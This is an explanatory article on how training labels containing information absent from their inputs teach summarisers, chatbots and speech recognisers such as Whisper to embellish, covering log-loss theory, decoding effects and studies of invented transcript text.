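# How Loosely Matched Training Labels Teach Models to Embellish

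## Labels that say more than their inputs

Computer models that summarise articles, transcribe speech or answer questions learn to do so from examples. A training example pairs an input with an output that counts as correct for it, and researchers call that output the label, or the reference. Sometimes the label contains things that nobody could have worked out from the input. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, give a small case from Gigaword, a collection of news text on which researchers train models to write headlines. The input is a sentence about Microsoft bringing out its first new operating system in five years. The label is the headline "Microsoft Makes Long-Awaited Software Upgrade Available to Businesses Thursday". The sentence gives no day. (It does not mention businesses either.)

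The person who wrote the headline presumably knew what day it was, but the model is given only the sentence. Training adjusts the model to make the headline more probable given that sentence. The usual penalty, log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label, and "Thursday" counts towards it like any other word. Since the sentence holds no clue to the day, about all the model can learn from that word is that a headline of this sort may well end in a day. Kang and Hashimoto therefore conclude that a model which gives "Thursday" a high probability here must also often invent dates for other stories.

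Unsupported content is anything in a label or an output that a reader could not infer from the input, even if it is true. Embellishment is plausible unsupported content that a model adds to its output. Speech recognisers, summarisers and chatbots all embellish, and researchers have tried to work out how much of this comes from labels like the Microsoft headline and how much from the models themselves. This matters because better labels can prevent only the embellishment that labels cause.

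### Where labels come from

Large datasets often take their labels from existing material instead of having someone write each one with the input in front of them. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on audio that already had a transcript on the internet. They cut the recordings into 30-second segments and paired each segment with the part of the transcript that fell inside it. This gave them 680,000 hours of labelled speech, compared with about 1,000 in a typical academic dataset and 5,140 in an earlier project that pooled seven existing datasets. Training on cheap labels that nobody has checked one by one is called weak supervision, and its main appeal is the amount of data it provides.

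*OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) gathered 17 million web transcripts to build an open counterpart to Whisper, and points out that many are the output of older speech recognisers. Television subtitles are another easy source, but their timing follows the audio only roughly. *Refining Transcripts With TV Subtitles by Prompt-Based Weakly Supervised Training of ASR* (Zhao and Van Hamme, 2025) treats them as hints for the recogniser rather than word-for-word labels.

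Labels in summarization datasets can also contain information that their inputs lack. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries that comes up often in research on embellishment. BBC articles often open with an introductory sentence, typically written by the article's author, and the web page marks it with its own HTML class, so a script can extract it. XSum uses that sentence as the label and the rest of the article as the input. The labels are good professional prose, but the journalist wrote each one to begin a story and could assume that readers of the rest had seen it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, note that such introductions often contain true information missing from the rest of the article.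 Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, describe another dataset, which uses the fact box on a person's Wikipedia page as the input and the page's first sentence as the label, although nobody wrote that sentence from the box.

Labels can say more than their inputs even when people are paid to write them. In several datasets for training chatbots, pairs of crowdworkers converse with a snippet of text about the topic in front of them, and their replies serve as labels. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, observe that the workers had little incentive to stick to the snippet. Some ignored it, some drew on what they already knew, and some took on a fictional persona. This is normal in conversation, but it makes the replies poor examples of how to report what a text contains.

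### How a label can fail to match its input

*Learning from Flawed Data* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example of a transcript with several errors. The speaker says "have a nice day", but the transcript reads "a very good day", which drops "have", adds "very" and replaces "nice" with "good".

Only some of these mismatches could teach a model to add things. No sound corresponds to "very", so the example rewards the model for producing a word without evidence. "Good" does the same, and it also replaces a word that the speaker did use. The missing "have" instead teaches the model to skip a word that is in the audio. A summariser trained only on labels with omissions would leave out facts it ought to report, but everything it did report could still be right. A measure that lumps omission together with embellishment can mislead. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language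 Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) therefore counts added, missing and wrong values separately before combining the counts into one error rate.

In their data, it is also hard to tell a loose paraphrase from an error. Crowdworkers wrote descriptions of restaurants from short records. The record for a coffee shop called Cotto lists English food, prices under £20, a low customer rating, a riverside location and a nearby pub. One worker covered all of it correctly. Another put the shop in the city centre. A third called it cheap and "one-star", and left out the food and the location. "Cheap" seems a fair rendering of prices under £20. "One-star" is more doubtful, since a low rating might mean two stars, or the ratings might not use stars. A model learns to paraphrase, as a summariser must, from labels that stay within what the input implies, but it learns to make small additions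 from labels that are more specific than the input. In one harmless example from XSum, the article places an accident on a beach south-west of Lisbon and the label puts it in Portugal, which any reader could infer.

Speech labels can also be out of step with the audio. Gao and colleagues cut audiobook recordings and the text of the books into equal pieces, but the cuts did not fall in the same places. A label might therefore begin with words from the previous piece of audio and stop before the current piece ends. They call this a shift error, and it both adds words that are not in the audio and omits words that are. The added words come from the same book and fit the sentence, so a model could learn from them to continue a sentence beyond what the audio supports.

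In the extreme case, the label belongs to a different input, and every word of it may be unsupported. This is a familiar problem in machine translation, where developers collect web pages that exist in two languages and use software to match the sentences. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, explain that the matching can go wrong between whole documents or between sentences, and that software may force a match where no translation exists. Parliamentary debates are easier to match than most websites because topics and changes of speaker show which passages belong together. Web pages also contain text that nobody translated, such as a copyright notice in the footer. A label that repeats this text could teach a model to copy, but it contains nothing that the input lacks.

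### Faithful, factual, and two kinds of hallucination

Researchers usually call unsupported or false output hallucination, but they do not all use the word in the same way. Much of the confusion goes away if they specify whether the output should agree with the input or with the world. An output is faithful if the input supports it, and factual if it is true of the world.

An output can be factual without being faithful. One XSum article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and its label refers to the 2016 election. The election did take place in 2016, but Maynez and colleagues point out that the article never gives the year. Conversely, if a newspaper misprinted the year American regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine as 2018 instead of 2019, a summary that repeated 2018 would be faithful to the newspaper but false.

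Researchers disagree on whether an addition like the "2016" in that label is a defect. Maynez and colleagues accept additions from background knowledge if they are true and improve the summary, but acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this. Dziri and colleagues count any reply that the given text does not support as hallucinated, even if it is true. According to Ji and colleagues, tolerance for hallucination is very low in summaries and higher in open-ended chat, where users want an engaging partner.

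How the writer came by the fact probably matters more for training. The journalist included "2016" from their own knowledge. Training on the label teaches a model to include a year, but gives it very little of the knowledge needed to get the year right. A model may have that knowledge from other text. One of the summarisers that Maynez and colleagues examined had already learned from a great deal of web text, and it correctly produced "2016" for this article. In the same sentence, it called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which is not the name of any Conservative member of parliament.

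Maynez and colleagues also divide hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the input. For example, another model's summary of the same article called Sadiq Khan the former mayor of London. The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but does not call him a former mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the input does not contain, such as the first name "Nigel", which a different model gave to Goldsmith. Ji and colleagues instead define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as something the source neither supports nor contradicts. The two definitions mostly agree, but they can classify the same error differently. One summary described Goldsmith as a former mayoral candidate, which the article does not confirm. Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because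 the model built it from words in the article, but under Ji and colleagues' definition it might well be extrinsic. Comparisons between papers that use different definitions therefore need some care.

Embellishment is mostly extrinsic, and a label like the Microsoft headline would probably teach a model to make extrinsic additions. An intrinsic error looks more like a failure to process the input correctly, though labels can contain intrinsic errors too.

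### Random errors and patterned ones

Every large dataset has mistakes, and many do little harm. Their effect depends on whether they form a pattern. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines random errors as those that vary unpredictably from item to item and do not push the labels in any particular direction. Systematic errors depart from the intended meaning in a consistent way.

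Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, explain why random labelling mistakes affect a learning program so differently from consistent ones. The program learns regularities in its data. If a person sorting utterances into categories makes occasional random mistakes, those mistakes contain no pattern to learn, and with enough data the program still finds the correct one. But the person might instead favour one category. For example, "yeah" can express agreement or merely show that the listener is still paying attention, and someone might habitually mark it as agreement. The program learns this habit as readily as it learns the real distinction. Worse, if the same person also labels the test data, the program scores well for reproducing the mistake. Reidsma and Carletta showed both effects in a simulation, where they could check the results against the true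 labels.

An intermediate possibility is that errors are more common for some inputs than for others. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes errors that occur regardless of the example, errors that depend on its true label, and errors that also depend on the input, as when an example is hard for anyone to classify. Human errors tend to be of the last kind. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) warns that a model may learn people's errors because they correlate with features of the text.

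This work mostly concerns labels that are single categories. When the label is a whole sentence, an error can be random in one respect and patterned in another. Given the input, it is more or less chance that the Microsoft headline has "Thursday" and not "Tuesday", but it is much less accidental that it has a day at all, because headline writers regularly name one. Five headlines with five different weekdays will not cancel out and teach a model to omit the day, because all five include one. If labels are matched to the wrong inputs haphazardly, they may be less dangerous in this respect than they look, because such pairs have little in common beyond being fluent text.

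### Learning from written answers and from choices

A chatbot first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. This makes it good at continuing documents but not yet at answering questions. Next comes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example inputs and outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. Contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the model trained on about 13,000 prompts with those answers as labels. Some prompts include a text to work from, and the answer should then contain only what the text supports. Many others are bare questions, which support almost none of the facts in a good answer, so it matters whether the model already learned those facts in its earlier training. If it didn't, abstention,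 or declining to answer, may be the better output.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses people's choices between answers. Ouyang and colleagues had their model write several answers to the same prompt and asked contractors to rank them. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these rankings, called preference data, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual assumption behind the scores, the Bradley-Terry model, under which a person is more likely to pick the higher-scoring of two answers when the gap between their scores is wider. The chatbot then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels. The label in RLHF is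 a rater's choice, and it can go wrong even if no person writes anything false, because the model can supply an unsupported detail and the rater can prefer the answer that has it. Some newer methods, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) groups as direct-alignment algorithms, adjust the chatbot from the preference data without first training a reward model.

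## Why likelihood training turns unsupported labels into guesses

Supervised fine-tuning minimises log loss, as does nearly all the training before it. A model gets the lowest possible log loss by reproducing unsupported content exactly as often as the labels contain it. If that content depends on something missing from the input, the model can only guess.

### What log loss rewards

Call the input x and the label y. A model gives each possible output a probability q(y|x), and its loss on one example is −log q(y|x). The same input could have had a different label, since another journalist would have written another headline, so let p(y|x) be the share of such labels that read y. The average loss on that input is then

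average loss = −[sum over y of p(y|x) × log q(y|x)]

Kang and Hashimoto show that this average has two parts. The first is the entropy of p, which measures how much the labels vary and doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's outputs have exactly the same distribution as the labels, whether or not x supports y.

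Suppose a developer trains a summariser on reviews of medical evidence. Of every 100 training summaries, 80 end with "The evidence is current to" and a month, and the other 20 simply stop. The dates are correct, because the writers knew when the search for studies ended, but they appear nowhere in the source text. They spread evenly over the 24 months from January 2015 to December 2016. (The example is invented, but Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, found the same phrase in real medical summaries.)

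If the model gives the phrase a probability of q, its average loss on that choice is −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q). With natural logarithms, the loss is lowest when q is 0.8, where it is 0.50. It rises to 0.93 when q is 0.99 and to 3.69 when q is 0.01. A faithful model would never write the phrase, so its loss would be infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Kang and Hashimoto consider this sensitivity to a few bad labels the main weakness of log loss. They prefer total variation distance, with loss truncation as a practical substitute.

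The same calculation gives each month a probability of 1/24. The model's loss is therefore log 24, or about 3.2, whichever month is in the label, and more training will not reduce it on new reviews.

### What the writer knew

Let z stand for whatever the writer knew that the input leaves out, which in the example is the month. The writer chose the label with z in mind, so its probability was p(y|x,z). The model has only x, and the best it can do is to average over the values that z might have had:

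p(y|x) = sum over z of p(z|x) × p(y|x,z)

Here p(z|x) is 1/24 for every month. A writer who knows the month names it with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends the summary without a date. Summing over the months gives a probability of 0.2 for a summary with no date and 0.8/24, or about 0.033, for a summary that names any particular month.

The post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, notes that drawing an output from p(y|x) is equivalent to drawing a value of z from p(z|x) and then writing as if one had observed it. The summariser in effect rolls a 24-sided die and reports the result in the words of someone who looked up the date. Those words show no sign of a guess, because the people who wrote the labels were not guessing.

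The model's probability of 1/24 for each month correctly reflects the missing date, but the reader sees only the sentence, not the probabilities. The model could in principle write that the source gives no date, but none of the labels contain such a statement, so a model that fits them gives it almost no probability.

The missing z can also be a skill. In the post's example, a person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator. A model that learns from this person's work will use the calculator just as rarely, even if its own arithmetic is much worse. According to the post, a developer who forgets to include some information in the input gets no error message, and the model fills the gap with a guess.

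### How decoding changes the number of false dates

A trained model produces probabilities, and the developer has to choose how to turn them into text, a step called decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most likely next word each time. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability. Exact search looks for the complete output with the highest probability. The table shows the results for 100 new reviews, assuming each has a true search date within the same 24 months. The last column shows the results when only 30 of the 100 training summaries contain the phrase.

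| Source of the summaries | Phrase in 80 of 100 labels | Phrase in 30 of 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 80 dates, all correct | 30 dates, all correct |
| Greedy decoding | 100 dates, about 4 correct | No dates |
| Sampling | About 80 dates, about 3 correct | About 30 dates, about 1 correct |
| Exact search | No dates | No dates |

When 80 of the 100 labels contain the phrase, the probability of including it is 0.8 and of leaving it out is 0.2, so greedy decoding includes it every time. The months are almost equally likely, so the model will probably choose whichever was slightly more common in training and repeat it for every review. That month is right about 4% of the time, so about 96 of every 100 outputs contain a false date, even though the 80 dates the human writers added were true.

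Greedy decoding can also remove an addition altogether. When the phrase is in 30 labels, stopping has a probability of 0.7, so greedy decoding always stops. If the share of labels with the phrase rose from just under half to just over half, the model would go from never adding a date to always adding one. Sampling has no such threshold and adds the phrase as often as it appeared in the labels, but about 96% of the dates are wrong.

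Exact search omits the date even when 80 labels include one. The dated summaries have a combined probability of 0.8, but it is split among 24 versions, so each is less likely than the undated summary, which has a probability of 0.2. With 24 versions, exact search would add a date only if more than 96% of the labels had one. With fewer possible dates, the threshold is lower. If the newest trial in a review narrowed the search date to three months, each of those dates would have a probability of 0.8/3, or 0.27, and exact search would add one. The model would then have better information than before, but two thirds of the dates it gave would be wrong, whereas before it gave no dates.

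Exact search, which finds a model's most probable output, can produce much worse translations than approximate methods. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) tested it on an English-German translation model with 2,169 test sentences. For 51.8% of them, the most probable output was an empty translation. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, while greedy decoding scored 29.3. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial outputs at each step, scored 30.3 when it kept ten. Neither greedy decoding nor beam search produced any empty translations.

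Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model, which fails to account for how much of the source a translation covers. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a perfect model could behave the same way. They imagine a scientific paper with 2^100 equally good abstracts, and training data that very occasionally has one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract is so improbable that one bad example in a trillion would make a bad text the most likely output, though sampling would almost never produce it. In a Chinese-English translation model, they found that the most likely translation was empty more often for longer sentences, even though the probability of an empty translation fell with length. This fits their account, because longer sentences have more possible translations to share the remaining probability.

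Exact search drops the date for much the same reason it can drop an entire translation. Beam search is more practical, and in the date example even a beam of two would omit the date, as long as the search keeps the finished summary as a candidate while it scores the possible months. But many systems divide an output's score by its length to avoid overly short translations, and this can bring the date back.

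### Why scattered errors wash out

Random mistakes behave differently from the shared phrase. Yoshida and colleagues describe a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. Stories sampled from a perfect model of this collection contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. But the correct spelling is the most likely choice for every word, so greedy decoding and exact search both produce a story with no mistakes.

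The same thing can happen with unsupported sentences. Suppose that 80 of the 100 medical summaries still end with an unsupported sentence, but each of the 80 is about something different and begins with a different word. Stopping now has a probability of 0.2 and each addition has a probability of 0.01, so greedy decoding stops. The labels contain as much unsupported content as before, but none of it appears in the output. Sampling in proportion to these probabilities would still add something 80% of the time, so scattered errors disappear from the output only if decoding favours the most likely words. Most common sampling methods do this to some degree, for example by ignoring the least likely words at each step.

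Real additions are rarely this scattered, because many sentences begin with the same few words. If 30 of the 80 additions began with "The", greedy decoding would write "The" and then have to finish the sentence somehow. A shared opening is enough to cause this, even if the additions have no fact or topic in common.

### How one guess leads to another

A model writes one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next, so a guessed date can affect the rest of the text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with a game. One box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records do not include what the expert knew beforehand.

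The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. But if the model plays the game itself, it picks a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, though the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The mistake comes from using the wrong rule to update on the choice. Let z be the location of the prize and a the box opened. When the expert opens a box, the choice is evidence about z, and Bayes' rule gives

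p(z|a) proportional to p(a|z) × p(z)

When the model opens a box without knowing z, its choice is not evidence about anything. In the notation of causal inference, where do(a) means that something outside the expert's usual process has fixed the choice,

p(z|do(a)) = p(z)

A model that learns only to predict the expert applies the first rule to its own choices as well.

The summariser has the same problem. Before it writes a date, there is a one in two chance that the search ended in 2016. Suppose it then guesses "September 2015". In the training summaries, that phrase came from people who knew the date, so it ruled out 2016. If the model continues the summary or answers a question about it, it will proceed as if the search could not have covered a trial from 2016, even though the chance that the search ended in 2016 is still one in two. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*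 (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example for chatbots, in which a model guesses that the author of a research paper is called Maxwell and then treats the name as established in later sentences.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines. The best one paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best machine in 60% of rounds. An imitator that treated its own past choices as evidence tended to repeat them. In one of three runs, it played the same poor machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. An imitator that used the causal rule tried more of the machines and eventually favoured the best one. Three runs of each imitator can only illustrate the effect, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied a similar game at much greater length. In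 some settings, an imitator that had learned only from the expert's records was still repeating its first random choice after 2,000 rounds. In others, it did as well as the expert. A slight change in how reliable the feedback was could determine which of these happened.

According to Ortega and colleagues, more data or a larger model does not remove the delusion, because the records never contain z. The delusion becomes negligible if the rest of the input reveals z, as it would if the review gave its search date somewhere. They propose letting the model make its own choice during training and then having the expert show what the right choice would have been.

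Douglas and colleagues found that a model can also learn from its own failures. They trained a small model on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The correct positions of ten switches never changed, but those of the other five were random, and only the experts knew them. The model learned to expect the lock to open whether or not its guesses were right. The researchers then trained it further on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. A measure of the gap between its expectations and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, and the model largely stopped predicting success when it had guessed. It still opened the lock only about 17% of the time, compared with 16% before, because the extra training could not supply the missing combination.

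### What the argument assumes

The calculation for the date example assumes enough data for the model to learn the true proportions. A real model might memorise some of its 100 training reviews along with their dates, or find an accidental link between a topic and a month. The result also depends on when training stops, since models tend to learn unsupported words late.

More data helps with some missing facts and not with others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider facts that a model could memorise, such as people's birthdays, and assume that the training text has no errors in it. An ideal model with unlimited text would make no mistakes. For any real model, they prove a lower limit on the error rate, which is roughly

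2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid outputs ÷ erroneous outputs) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities fail to distinguish valid statements from random errors in an even mixture of the two. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. Training on log loss pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities alone. For facts with no pattern, the lower limit on the error rate is about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model that has had only this training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. More text about the same people would lower that figure, but a new review's search date can't be learned from any amount of text about old reviews.

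The argument also assumes that the model is flexible enough to match the labels. A model that is too simple can produce errors that none of its labels contain. Kang and Hashimoto show this by fitting a single bell curve to data that form two separate clumps. Likelihood training heavily penalizes giving either clump a very low probability, so the curve stretches across both, and its peak falls in the gap, where there are hardly any data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of language model that looks only at the previous two words. It cannot tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind" or "his mind", because it does not see the word "She".

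Finally, new inputs have to resemble the training inputs. If a hospital used the summariser on reviews from 2026, its 2015 and 2016 dates would be right 0% of the time instead of 4%. The phrase itself might also be out of place if the new reviews came from a publisher that never gives search dates.

Recent work on chatbots suggests that hidden information can cause problems in large models too. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of a model, the student, writes an answer. A second copy, the teacher, is given a reference solution and assigns probabilities to each next word in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that in one common version of this method, the best the student can do is match the teacher's probabilities averaged over the references the teacher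 might have been given. This average is the same sum over z as before, with the reference as z.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, measured the effect in five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They counted how often the student asserted an unsupported answer and built a derivation around it as if it were known. The rate rose during training from 13 to 37 per 10,000 answers, while the average score on competition mathematics fell from 59.6 to 53.2. They then left the teacher unchanged but let the student see a complete answer during training too, namely its own. Late in training, the student made 45% fewer of these unsupported assertions and scored about six points higher in mathematics.

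This is good evidence that the gap in information is a cause, although the change also altered what the student was practising. Even at its worst, the problem affected fewer than 0.4% of answers, far below the rates in the date example. One likely reason is that a student can often work out a mathematical answer from the question. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, likewise treats extra information for the teacher as safe if the student can reconstruct it from its own input, and harmful if the student has to presuppose it.

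## Speech recognisers trained on web captions

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of web audio whose transcripts sometimes contain words that nobody spoke. Early versions tended to name the speaker, usually wrongly, and OpenAI fixed this by changing the labels. Whisper also produces whole sentences when the audio contains only silence or noise. Bad labels probably contribute to this as well, but that is harder to show.

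### What Whisper learned from

The 680,000 hours include 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English and 125,000 hours of foreign speech with English translations. Radford and colleagues kept the transcripts' own wording and punctuation but tried to remove bad transcripts. Many of these came from older speech recognisers, which leave traces such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. They also compared the language of the speech with that of the transcript. If the two differed, they kept the pair as a translation example when the transcript was in English and dropped it otherwise.

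These filters missed many faulty transcripts. After training a first model, the developers ranked their data sources by size and by how many errors the model made on them, then inspected the sources by hand. They found more machine-made captions, as well as many transcripts that covered only part of the speech or were out of sync with it. They removed the poor sources they identified, but this kind of inspection is best at finding large sources with obvious faults. A source with accurate captions and one line of credits at the end of each video would hardly stand out. The developers found another mistake when the model did unexpectedly badly at translating Welsh. Most of the 9,000 hours of training data labelled as Welsh turned out to be English speech with English captions.

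Some of the 30-second segments contain no speech. The developers kept a fraction of these and trained Whisper to output a special no-speech token for them instead of text. But captions sometimes continue after the speech ends. If a caption file shows the subtitler's name during the closing music, that name can become the segment's label, which trains Whisper to produce text for music.

Despite these faults, training on web transcripts produced a very dependable recogniser. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a model trained on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings. They used the standard measure, word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Both models scored 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test. On 13 other tests, including phone calls, meetings and accented speech, Whisper averaged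 12.8% and the other model 29.3%.

Whisper's accuracy depended heavily on the amount of training data. When Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized version on 3,405 hours, its word error rate was 30.5% in English and 92.4% in other languages. Training on all the data lowered the rates to 9.9% and 29.2%. A developer who insisted on hand-checked transcripts would have to give up much of this gain. Stricter automatic filtering sacrifices less accuracy. Ngo and colleagues cut 3 million hours of web audio to 1 million and still came close to Whisper, with word error rates of 12.8% on short recordings and 11.0% on long ones, compared with Whisper's 12.4% and 10.5%.

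An average word error rate can hide embellishment. If clips are about 15 words long, a recogniser that adds a ten-word sentence to one in every 100 raises its word error rate by only about 0.7 percentage points.

### The invented speaker names

During development, Whisper models tended to write the speaker's name, which was plausible but almost always wrong. Radford and colleagues traced this to the training transcripts, many of which name the speaker. The transcribers knew who was talking, but the model receives at most 30 seconds of audio, in which people seldom say their own names. The model can therefore only guess the name, as with the search date in the medical summaries.

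The developers then trained the models briefly on the transcripts that did not name speakers, and the guessing stopped.

This is unusually direct evidence that labels can cause embellishment. Researchers who find invented text in a model's output often can't change or even see the labels they suspect caused it. Here the developers had the labels and found a pattern in them that matched the error. When they removed the pattern, the error went away, though the model's design and the loss stayed the same. If Whisper had guessed names merely because the audio was uninformative, the extra training should not have helped, since the audio still didn't reveal who was speaking.

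Brief further training was enough to remove the habit of naming speakers, even though Whisper had learned it over two to three passes through the whole dataset. The model may have learned naming as a convention that some transcripts follow, which it could drop without relearning anything about speech.

The evidence has gaps. Radford and colleagues don't report how many names the model invented before or after the change. They also don't compare the result with a model that received the same extra training on transcripts with names, though it would be surprising if that had worked, because the model would still have been rewarded for guessing. The transcripts without names may also differ in other ways, such as by including fewer interviews.

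### Sentences that nobody spoke

Whisper continued to add other kinds of text. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They cut nearly 40 hours of English recordings of 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, and sent the segments to OpenAI's transcription service twice in the spring of 2023.

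The researchers ran every segment through Whisper twice because invented text tended to change between runs, while the real transcription stayed much the same. In one segment the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this nearly correctly both times but then added a recipe, with softened butter in a mixing bowl in the April run and an egg wash in the May run. The researchers checked by hand the segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the speech. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%.

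The true rate was probably higher, because this method misses anything Whisper invented in the same words both times. It is most likely to miss stock phrases.

Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful. Violence, sexual content or stereotypes appeared in 19%. Whisper turned one sentence about a boy and an umbrella into a story about a killer with a "terror knife". Invented names, relationships or illnesses appeared in 13%. In 8%, the text sounded like a video presenter, thanked viewers or sent them to a website. After a speaker broke off with "Cinderella danced with the prince and", Whisper added "Thank you for watching!"

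Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Pauses probably explain part of the gap. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. In a regression that also included age, sex, education and other characteristics, segments with a larger silent share or more words were more likely to have invented text, and aphasia itself was no longer significant at the 5% level. But pauses don't reliably predict which segments will have invented text. Among speakers with aphasia, the silent share averaged 42.4% in segments with invented text and 40.6% in the rest.

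The researchers also sent the 187 segments to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, none of which invented anything comparable. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI, but the comparison cannot establish that, because it included only segments on which Whisper had failed. It would have missed any segment that Whisper transcribed correctly but for which another service invented text. The result does show that nothing in these recordings forces a recogniser to add text. Whisper itself had improved by December 2023, when it invented text for only 12 of the 187.

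### Stock phrases and subtitle credits

Recordings without speech make a cleaner test, since any words in the transcript are wrong. For *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) collected 301,317 such recordings, including animals, machines, weather, artificial noise and silence. They used the recordings' tags to leave out voices and music. Whisper large-v3, a later version, wrote words for 40.3% of the recordings.

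About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and another tenth were "thanks for watching". Whisper produced 41,231 different texts, but the 1,270 that occurred more than once made up two thirds of the cases.

What Whisper writes seems to depend on a recording's length, and less on the particular sound than one might expect. Barański and colleagues trimmed or extended 200 of the recordings to several lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds, and it usually wrote something different when the length changed. About 84% of the outputs at one second and at 30 seconds were among the 30 most common phrases, compared with 47% at ten seconds. Length also mattered when the researchers added sounds to 80 recordings of speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They detected stock phrases or repetitive loops in 0.3% of the transcripts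 with one second of added sound and in 44.5% with 30 seconds.

Many of the phrases look like video captions, but some are stronger evidence of bad labels than others. People say "thanks for watching" aloud, so an accurate transcript can contain it. Hardly anyone reads out "subtitles by the Amara.org community", a credit from a website where volunteers write subtitles. Whisper almost certainly learned that line from labels containing words that were not in the audio. Another phrase on the list credits a transcriber by name. The Amara.org line made up only 0.46% of the invented outputs, or roughly 560 recordings.

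OpenAI released the model but not its training data, so outsiders can only infer which captions taught it these phrases. Koenecke and colleagues connect the presenter-style text to press reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos. But those reports describe how OpenAI used the finished model, not what it was trained on.

### Where the behaviour sits inside Whisper

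Two studies from 2026 measured the problem on standard collections of everyday sounds and then tried to suppress it inside the model. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) found that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 44.25% of clips from ESC-50, 76.08% from UrbanSound8K and 21.35% from a speech-free part of FSD50K. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reported rates of about 96% on UrbanSound8K and 75% on FSD50K for the same model.

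The gap probably comes mostly from how the two teams counted. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discard a transcript whenever Whisper gives the no-speech token a probability above 0.6. Aparin and colleagues follow a more lenient rule in OpenAI's software, which keeps such a transcript if Whisper gave its words a high enough average probability. Whisper often gives high probabilities to text it invents, so this rule keeps much of it.

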